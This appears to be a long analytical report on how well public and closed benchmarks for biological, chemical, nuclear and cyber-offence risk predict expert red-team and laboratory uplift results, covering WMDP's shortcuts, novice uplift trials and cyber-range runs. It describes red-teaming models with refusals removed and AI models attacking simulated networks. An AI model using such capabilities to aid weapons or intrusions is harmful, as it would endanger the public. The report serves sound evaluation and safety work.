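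This overlap matters less for a test of hazardous knowledge than for a test of reasoning, because a model that has memorised a hazardous fact can still repeat it to a user. But it weakens the inference that a model that knows the facts can also apply them, and forecasts of expert findings depend on that inference. Li and colleagues suggest writing questions from papers published after a model's training data ends, which would mean paying experts to write new questions for each generation of models.

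### How the domains compare

These obstacles weigh differently on each domain. WMDP's question counts give a rough idea of how much its makers could publish.

| Domain | Questions in WMDP | Main obstacles | What a public test can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | Hazardous answers, laboratory skill | Published science close to the hazardous parts |
| Chemistry | 412 | Hazardous answers, laboratory skill, mixed topics | A smaller range of the same sort |
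| Nuclear and radiological | 0 | Classified knowledge | Mostly neighbouring subjects, such as policy |
| Cyber offence | 2,225 | Real targets, which are often secret | Knowledge and much of the practical skill |

In biology, much of the relevant science is already in journals, so question writers can get fairly close to the hazardous parts. Chemistry is harder because, as Li and colleagues explain, a single topic can contain both harmless and highly sensitive questions. They tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cyber offence from models, but not of chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

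Cyber offence is the easiest of these subjects to test in public. The real task happens on a computer and needs no laboratory, so a benchmark can set up a machine with deliberate security flaws and have a program check whether the model got in. Many public exercises work this way. When Li and colleagues asked experts which questions worried them, most of the concern was about biology and chemistry.

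But some cyber testing also has to stay closed, because publishing it would reveal the weaknesses it found. In AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed US official describes a test of Anthropic's Mythos model on highly secure government systems. The official said the model found weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

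Public tests with "nuclear" in the title may test something quite different from weapons knowledge. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a benchmark of how models answer questions about nuclear policy, so a model could do well on it without knowing how any part of a weapon works.

### Nuclear testing and government specialists

Anthropic says the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes it hard for a private company to assess the risk alone. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the US nuclear weapons stockpile. The NNSA's experts could not share their knowledge with Anthropic, so the company gave them access to its models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the experts tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Anthropic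 believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

After a year of red-teaming, the agency gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign.

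Testing the classifier was difficult because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the agency had to protect its secrets. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, from examples that the agency supplied. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, whose staff checked whether the labels were right.

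The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, the share of harmful prompts in the test must have been about

(1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the actual false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%. In real use, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A later step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless.

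These numbers describe a safeguard. Anthropic's account does not include the agency's findings on what the models could do, so outsiders cannot compare those findings with any benchmark.

In an early version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tracked all four CBRN domains as one category, but it has since changed this classification. For its o1 model, OpenAI brought in nine radiological and nuclear specialists, screened for industry and government experience. They questioned a version of the model without refusal training, so their findings were about its capabilities.

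OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) then split the category. Biological and chemical capabilities stayed among the "Tracked" risks, for which OpenAI has mature tests and safeguards. Nuclear and radiological capabilities became a "Research" category, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and advanced tests. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It does not say which of these criteria nuclear and radiological capabilities failed to meet. If the problem was measurability, their lower status reflects the difficulty of testing and does not show that the danger is small.

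### How WMDP's makers built a public substitute

WMDP is a test of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber offence. Academics and technical consultants wrote it in roughly these steps:

1. They drew up a threat model for each subject, which is an account of the stages an attacker would go through and where an AI model might help.
2. For each stage, they looked for knowledge that was close to the hazardous knowledge but less dangerous.
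3. They wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one for quality.
4. Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it at once.
5. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content.
6. Outside lawyers helped to assess the set against the two main bodies of US export rules.

In the second step, Li and colleagues looked for precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. If that knowledge were the recipe for a restaurant's secret sauce, a precursor question would be about the stock the cook makes first, a neighbour question about a similar sauce in a published cookbook, and a component question about one of the ingredients. Among people who haven't seen the recipe, those who can answer many such questions probably know more about the sauce than those who can't.

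The team also left out most defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures. They wanted researchers to use WMDP for unlearning, which is further training that removes particular knowledge from a model, and unlearning should not remove knowledge that helps keep laboratories safe.

The expert review removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private set. They then tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on both the private and public sets before and after unlearning. Accuracy on the two sets was similar each time, and they conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

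The comparison shows that leaving out the most sensitive questions did not change the scores much. It covered only two models, each in two states, and 122 questions give a margin of error of about 9 points. The same project also produced both question sets in the same format, so any weakness in the format would affect them equally. No expert red team took part, so the comparison cannot show whether the scores predict what an expert could get from the model.

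The unlearning results also suggest that WMDP's biology questions overlap heavily with ordinary virology. When Li and colleagues reduced Zephyr-7B's score on those questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, its score on a general virology exam fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, while its college biology score barely changed. Some of the virology loss may come from imprecise unlearning, but a developer who uses WMDP to forecast biological red-teaming results should still check whether it predicts them any better than a standard virology exam.

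Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts. They suggest that a score above some threshold could lead to red-teaming by biosecurity experts.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data from which they had removed text about hazardous biology. These models did worse than an ordinary model on WMDP, but they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A low score may therefore mean little for a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with the same search tool could find the passage directly, which limits how much the model helps.

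### Shortcuts in the questions

Because WMDP is public, other researchers could look for faults in it, and they found several. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is the correct one in 42% of the biology questions. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct. A small model, gemma-2b-it, answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and it still did so for 39 of them without seeing the question.

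O'Brien and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They gave three models the answer options for WMDP's 1,273 biology questions without the questions themselves. The models scored between 50% and 55%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. All three were right on the same 405 questions (32%), whereas blind guessing would produce about 20 such questions. Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the reported training data for the best of the three, Llama 3.3, ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

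When O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions, their ordinary model's score fell from 52.8% to 43.2%. They also tried a format that doesn't show the model the answer options. Instead, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for length, and picks the highest. The model scored 36.3% on the 1,076 questions that suit this format. The same model can therefore look moderately knowledgeable or not much better than chance, depending on which version of the test a developer runs.

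Some of the 405 questions may still be useful. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model may choose the can through a shortcut, because it is the only drink, or it may work out that the question must be about recycling, which takes some knowledge.

The results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that the 405 WMDP questions that can be answered by picking the longest option also test knowledge of biology. A model that knows little biology should be about as good as any other at picking the longest option, yet the ordinary model scored 73% on these questions and the model with the most heavily filtered training data scored 49%. Removing the questions therefore also discards some information about what a model knows.

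The evidence of shortcuts in the cyber questions is weaker. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at questions on which an attack raised a model's accuracy after unlearning. The longest option was correct in 52% of those 21 questions, compared with 14% of the 7 others. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance.

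Researchers still use the benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) evaluates unlearning methods by their accuracy on the biology and cyber questions. Comparing results across papers takes care because the question sets vary in size. The conference version, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 3,668 questions, and O'Brien and colleagues used a biology set smaller than the 1,520 questions in the longer version.

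### Restricted and closed tests

A benchmark's makers can also restrict access to its questions so that the general public can't see them, as Götting and co-authors did with the Virology Capabilities Test. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as a challenging multiple-choice test that goes beyond text. Images bring a question closer to what a scientist sees at the bench, but answering it still falls short of doing the lab work.

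The owner of a restricted test can give the questions to approved developers or run the test for them. Developers who have the questions can test every new version quickly, but each extra copy could leak. If the owner runs the test, fewer people see the questions, but developers have to wait for the results and trust them. Either way, restricting access reduces the hazard and slows contamination, but qualified question writers are still scarce and a written test still isn't a laboratory exercise.

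Anyone can download the WMDP questions, but researchers must apply for the accompanying collection of biology papers, and the 122 most sensitive questions stay private. A private set can also help detect contamination. If a new model does far better on the public questions than on comparable private ones, it has probably seen the public ones in training.

Government testers can go further because they may work with classified material. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards.

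In June 2026, AP reported that a new executive order had set up a voluntary system for the federal government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has a key part in the government's voluntary testing programme, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

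Closed testing also depends on who gets access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a report that the White House asked both companies not to share their September 2026 models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. The institute had already missed out on testing Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, although it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. If only one government's testers see a model, nobody can check whether another's would have reached the same result.

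### Whether the tests should be open

Supporters of open tests can point to WMDP, where outside researchers found the shortcuts because they could download the questions and run the test with only the answer choices. A closed test written by equally capable people could keep the same faults for years. Li and colleagues also argue that private evaluations hold back research and cover so few routes to harm that a model can do badly on them and still be dangerous in other ways. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more generally to accepting claims about AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

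The case for closed tests is that they can include the questions that matter most. WMDP has no questions on nuclear weapons, and its most sensitive biology questions had to be removed. Outside checking can't make up for that missing content. Closed questions are also less likely to leak into training data, so their scores should stay meaningful for longer.

Outsiders can do some of the checking without seeing the questions. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers may leave details out of public documents to reduce misuse, especially if auditors can see them. The owner of a closed CBRN test could publish the number of questions, the margin of error and the score that models get when shown only the answer options. None of this would reveal a hazardous fact, and publishing that score would have exposed WMDP's main fault at the start.

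Closed testing makes it hard to study whether cheap benchmarks predict expert findings. CAISI's evaluations, many of them on models with reduced safeguards, may be among the best material for such a study. Its staff could compare their findings with the same models' public benchmark scores and publish only the correlation and its margin of error.

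## Biology and chemistry: test scores against expert and laboratory findings

No published study appears to pair many models' biology or chemistry scores with their expert red-team ratings or uplift results. Vaccaro and colleagues proposed a regression on such data, but nobody seems to have fitted one. Evidence on whether scores predict these outcomes therefore has to come from trials that compare people with and without a model, and from system cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model.

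The closest thing to a paired comparison is a set of uplift ratios (U) that Anthropic published for several Claude models and that Vaccaro and colleagues collected:

| Task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | – |
| Reconstructing a virus | 1.32 | – | 1.82 | 1.97 |

In both rows U rises with the models' general ability, as benchmarks would predict. But three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the rows are not independent because they share two models. The ratios also vary between trials. For drafting acquisition plans, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 2.1 in its system card but 1.5 in the later trial in the table. That difference is three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, so a change of participants or graders may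 matter as much as a change of model.

### From written questions to laboratory work

Tests in these subjects range from written questions to laboratory work. The simplest measure knowledge. In troubleshooting tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the model must identify what went wrong in an experiment. In agentic tests, it produces a design that a program can check. Expert red teams question the model at length and judge how useful its answers would be. In laboratory trials, people try to carry out a procedure themselves.

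As Li and colleagues argued for WMDP, a low score on written questions is more telling than a high one, since each later stage brings new ways to fail. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of agentic biology tasks, recommends tests that match the individual steps of a pathway to harm, so that developers can combine the results into an estimate for the whole pathway. If the steps are independent, the estimate is

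P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of getting through one step. Five steps at 80% give 33%, and five at 90% give 59%. A gain of ten points per step, which looks modest on a benchmark, nearly doubles the chance of finishing. But one step that no program can test, such as keeping cells alive by hand, can undo the calculation. If a novice manages that step 10% of the time, the 59% becomes 6%.

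### What novices get from a high-scoring model

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's test performance remains when a novice uses it. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only web search. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program but were novices in biology, did longer agentic and design tasks, usually one each. The longest allowed up to 13 hours. Participants could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

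Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so U was about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues give a higher figure, 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares p/(1 − p) in the two groups and always lies further from 1 than the ratio of the success rates. The gain varied considerably between tests:

| Test | Internet only | With models | U |
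|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 |
| One coding task from *ABC-Bench* | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| Long-form virology tasks | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |

On the first two tests, novices with models also beat experts who worked without them. The experts scored 0.222 and 0.310.

The exception in the last row probably arose because Zhang and colleagues included the published paper that underlies the long-form task in both groups' instructions, so participants without models already had the most useful source. They also accidentally left out a required part of the prompt, and the models refused some requests. The result still shows that uplift depends on what resources people already have, which a model's score does not measure.

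Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 0.492, while novices with models scored 0.253, about half as much. On LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, models alone scored 0.605 and novices with models scored 0.422, about 30% lower. Most novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when two models disagreed. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

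On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with models scored higher than the best model alone, by contrast (0.278 versus 0.211). Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. This result is less reliable than the others because a few participants found the exam's questions online, which led the team to stop collecting data on it early.

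### The laboratory trial

That study still measured the outcome with test questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had people work in a laboratory instead. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

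The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The tasks were accurately measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus, and measuring genetic material. The middle three made up the core sequence. Hong and colleagues gave the participants goals but no protocols, and an inventory that included reagents they did not need. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

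The trial is a direct test of benchmark scores, because Hong and colleagues chose the models for their results on VCT and on tests of laboratory protocols and DNA assembly. Participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The results were:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | One-sided P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
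| Core sequence completed | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cells grown successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cells grown successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

Hong and colleagues had registered the core sequence in advance as the primary outcome. Only four people with models and five without completed it, so the 95% interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. Growing cells was the only task with a significant difference, and only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

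With so few completions, Hong and colleagues decided after the trial to pool all five tasks in one statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. In the same analysis, the estimated gain for the core sequence was only 1.32, compared with almost 2.9 if a gain of 1.42 simply multiplied across three tasks.

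Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, more people in the group with models reached the step than in the other group. Models may have helped people start the tasks and get further without helping many of them finish in eight weeks.

### Why the laboratory gain was smaller

Both trials used models of the same generation, but novices with models did more than three times as well as those without on test questions, and perhaps 1.4 times as well in the laboratory. High scores may overstate how much models help people in practice, or the laboratory trial may have been too small, too early or too dependent on novices to show the full effect.

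Participants' experience supports the first explanation. Models gave workable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with models asked for materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

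Benchmark questions also come from experts and use expert vocabulary. A novice has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong, and neither skill affects a model's test score. In a survey linked to the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core sequence, about five times the actual figure. They predicted 12% for people without models, so they underestimated the difficulty of the work as well as overestimating the models.

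The trial's small size is a serious objection to reading its main result as "no uplift". Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the rate without models was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, also notes that frequent failures in both groups weakened the trial. The same problem was worse in Reflection AI's trial, where 17 of the 20 novices scored zero.

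The pooled estimate is more informative. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large an uplift would be a safety concern, and give U ≥ 5 as an example. The estimate's upper limit of 2.62 makes a gain that large unlikely for a typical task with these models and users, but the trial does not rule out a doubling.

Comparing values of U also exaggerates the gap between the two studies. More than half of the people without models succeeded in growing cells, so U could not have exceeded 1/0.553, or about 1.8, even if everyone with a model had succeeded. On VCT, where novices without models scored 0.051, U could have reached almost 20. The gap is smaller but remains when measured with odds ratios, which have no such ceiling. The odds ratio is about 1.8 for growing cells and 4.16 across Zhang and colleagues' tests.

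The result may also not hold for newer models. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, particularly because newer systems may combine models with specialised biology software and automated laboratories.

It is less clear how much the novices limited what the models could contribute. Forty percent of those with model access never uploaded an image, though they could have shown a model their cells. But participants who used the models more did not clearly do better, and those with more experience of biology or of models did not gain measurably more from access. These comparisons all come from one task among people who were nearly all beginners, so they provide little evidence about what a trained biologist could get from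 the same models.

Both explanations are therefore partly right. Paper tests overstated how much mid-2025 models helped novices in the laboratory, and the trial could not establish whether the real gain was zero or a doubling. A forecast could correct for a consistent overstatement, but predictive validity depends on whether models with higher scores give more help than models with lower scores. Neither trial can show this, because participants switched freely between models and each study produced one combined result.

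Earlier trials do not provide the missing evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues list one in which 15 teams planned attacks on paper (U = 0.94) and an OpenAI trial with 100 participants (U = 1.15). Neither result was significant. The trials also used different tasks and methods, so a trend across them could reflect the methods as easily as the models.

### Scores and expert ratings for Claude Mythos 5

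Anthropic published both test scores and expert and laboratory findings in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.

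The older automated tests concern CB-1. On these, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview, its predecessor as Anthropic's most capable model:

| Model | Long-form virology, task 1 | VCT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The experts ranked the two Mythos models in the opposite order. A red team from the consulting firm Deloitte found that Mythos 5 was better overall than Mythos Preview, produced more realistic plans and criticized its own work better. Several other red-teamers called it the strongest model they had evaluated. A developer relying on these two scores to decide whether to repeat expert testing would have concluded that nothing had changed.

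Anthropic used an early version of Mythos 5 with its refusals removed for both the CB-1 tests and the red-teaming, so different safeguards cannot explain the disagreement. Much of the drop in the long-form task score came from the model's writing style. Its answers were shorter than Opus 4.7's and skipped small steps that earn points under the scoring rubric. Anthropic does not regard the lower score as a real loss of ability.

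The experts' ratings also have weaknesses. The red-teamers graded the feasibility of some scenarios they had helped write, and they presumably knew they were testing a new model. Anthropic also could not test the biological designs in a laboratory before release. Still, the outside and internal experts reached similar conclusions, and the results of newer automated tests were consistent with those conclusions.

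Those newer tests concern CB-2 and use unpublished biological data, so models cannot have seen the answers in training. In one, models predict whether modified versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble correctly. Mythos 5 had the highest median score under all five conditions. Several earlier models did worse when Anthropic gave them training data that could mislead them, while Mythos 5's performance stayed steady. In another, models predict the properties of RNA sequences and design new ones. Mythos 5 beat all earlier models at predicting the best sequences, although Mythos Preview had better median designs. These harder tests showed an improvement that the older virology tests did not.

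Anthropic's strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But every team used the model, so the exercise can't show whether the specialists would have won without it.

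Even so, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, though it is close to the threshold. Red-teamers reported that it rarely produced new ideas, tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones, and often carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them. In a separate exercise, five teams of three developed catastrophic scenarios with its help, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. None of the automated tests directly measures originality or judgement over a long project, so their scores could not have predicted the weaknesses that led to Anthropic's conclusion.

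### Chemistry has fewer scores to compare

All the automated tests in the Mythos 5 portfolio were about biology, so there is no score to compare with the chemists' findings, which were in some ways more worrying. Expert chemists rated the model's help at or near specialist level, above the median rating in biology. A developer relying on the biology scores for both subjects would have had no warning of this difference.

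Anthropic also ran a trial in which seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. The company reports significant uplift over the internet group, with most ratings moderate, but a control group of three is too small for a precise estimate. The model was more useful to people who already knew more chemistry. If that pattern holds generally, a trial with novices will understate what an expert can get from a model, and a single benchmark score cannot predict both results.

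Some of the weaknesses the chemists found would be easy to test automatically. The model made arithmetic errors and wrote molecular structures incorrectly, and a program could check thousands of answers for such errors using questions unrelated to weapons. The chemists also noticed that the model stated invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones. A benchmark could measure this by asking for the model's confidence along with each answer. These tests would show whether the errors become rarer in new models, but not whether an expert user would catch them.

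### Judgements on successive models

Every new model gets a final judgement from its developer, which might seem a convenient outcome to predict. The *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes uplift trials, red-teaming and a range of automated tests, after which Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. The table compares the evidence and the judgement for that model and several later ones.

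| Model | Some of the test evidence | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | U of 2.5 for drafting acquisition plans | Could not rule out a need for ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | VCT 0.47 | No advance on its most capable model |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | VCT 0.56, stronger red-team ratings | CB-1, short of CB-2 but near the border |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Virology marginally above Mythos 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 |
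| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Modest differences from Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, not CB-2 |

The last three models all fall in the same category, and Anthropic also put Mythos 5.1 there, "with some uncertainty". This leaves no variation for a score to predict, as when a red team breaks every model. The definition of the category may also have changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

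The judgements are also not independent of the scores. Anthropic says the automated tests lent some support to the CB-1 decision for Mythos 5, but that it would have treated the model as CB-1 by default because it was stronger than earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance the capability frontier. Anthropic also placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its more capable models and judged, with some uncertainty, that it gives limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons. A general ability score may therefore predict the judgement partly because Anthropic took general ability into account.

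Claude Opus 5 is a better test because its scores and expert opinion pointed to different conclusions. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model did marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology and scored 162.1 on Anthropic's general capability index, against 161 for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. A forecast based on either result would rate the two models about equal. Anthropic nevertheless considered Opus 5 weaker in biology, because it wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks. thezvi asks why Fable 5 should then need stricter biological filters than Opus 5. The question is reasonable, since differences this small could be noise and the case for treating the models differently depends on the experts' judgement.

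In the autumn, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations but did not improve on several of the failings that mattered to experts and had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic still gave it the expanded biological safeguards of the Fable models.

A general ability score can also miss a model's specialised skills. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by further training its flagship GPT-5.5, and reports that Rosalind is better at biology but comparable elsewhere. A score based mainly on other subjects would rate the two about equally. After testing Rosalind on biology and chemistry, OpenAI placed it at its "High" level for those subjects, below "Critical".

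### When a benchmark can warn but not rank

Saturation makes all these comparisons harder. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use to relate ability to score, a small gain in ability raises the score in proportion to

s × (1 − s)

where s is the current score. The product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. The same improvement in a model therefore moves the score only about a fifth as far near the top, where random variation can easily hide it.

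An alarm threshold can stop being useful well before models reach the maximum score on a benchmark. Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable once it reaches the expert average of 0.221. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 all scored more than twice that, so the threshold doesn't distinguish between them. VCT scores could still rise well above 0.57, but the best two models were only 0.01 apart. On a test of 300 questions, the margin of error for a score of 0.56 would be nearly 0.06.

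A score above the threshold is still a reason for concern. The threshold also remains useful for smaller models and for models whose developers have filtered biology out of the training data, since a score well below the expert average would be informative. Frontier models have scored above the threshold for several generations, so developers can't learn from another such score whether the newest model is more dangerous than the last.

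A model can also exceed some warning thresholds and not others. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on the second long-form virology task, above Anthropic's limit of 0.80, but fell short of the limit on the first. On a test of whether models can evade DNA suppliers' screening, it stayed below the lower of two levels of concern. Anthropic is not confident that differences on that test reflect real success, and these results did not change its decision to treat the model as CB-1.

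Harder tests and finer measures can recover some of the lost information. On the RNA task, Anthropic originally reported how well models predicted the properties of all the sequences and how good their single best design was. It now also reports how well they predict the properties of the top 5% of sequences and the median quality of their designs, because these measures separate recent models better. The company kept the original measures for its thresholds. That is sensible, because a measure chosen for separating the models already tested may partly reflect noise. Only results from later models, together with new expert ratings, can show whether such a measure tracks a real difference.

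## Cyber offence: short exercises against full attack simulations

Testers of cyber offence can get closer to the paired data that biology lacks, because they can simulate both a whole attack and its separate parts on computers they control. A program scores both kinds of test, so testers can repeat them with every new model. They can also switch off refusals in both.

A full attack simulation has a fixed task and scoring rule, so it is an elaborate benchmark rather than red-teaming. But it demands much more of a model than a short exercise does. If scores on short exercises can't predict results in the simulation, they are unlikely to predict what skilled human attackers would achieve with the same model.

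### Flags and ranges

A capture-the-flag exercise is a small, self-contained hacking puzzle. Testers hide some text, called the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model must find and use the weakness to read the flag. A program then checks the model's answer against the hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 96 such short tasks at four difficulty levels. The easiest are for people with a technical job and little knowledge of security, and the hardest are for experts with more than ten years' experience.

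A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines and involves a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and tries to gain full control of it. It may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while AISI allows only 2.5 million per attempt for most comparisons on the short tasks.

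### Models that took both tests

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reported the first complete run of the range. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) added GPT-5.5 and a later saved version of Mythos Preview. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI) compared two open-weight models with older closed ones. A joint assessment of Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) used the same range and ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks in which a model gets a known software flaw and tries to build a working attack from it.

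| Model | Short exercises | Average steps, of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's tasks | Fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's tasks, 24% on ExploitBench | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Level with GLM-5.2 on AISI's tasks | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% on ExploitBench | 17 | 1 of 10 |
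| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 73% on AISI's expert tasks | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% on five of AISI's six longest tasks | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint, May) | 100% on all six longest tasks | – | 6 of 10 |
| Leading US models (July) | Most severe outcome on 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Scores on the short exercises and results on the range broadly rise together, but the range results are much lower. GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the longest tasks in the short suite but finished the range in fewer than a third of its runs.

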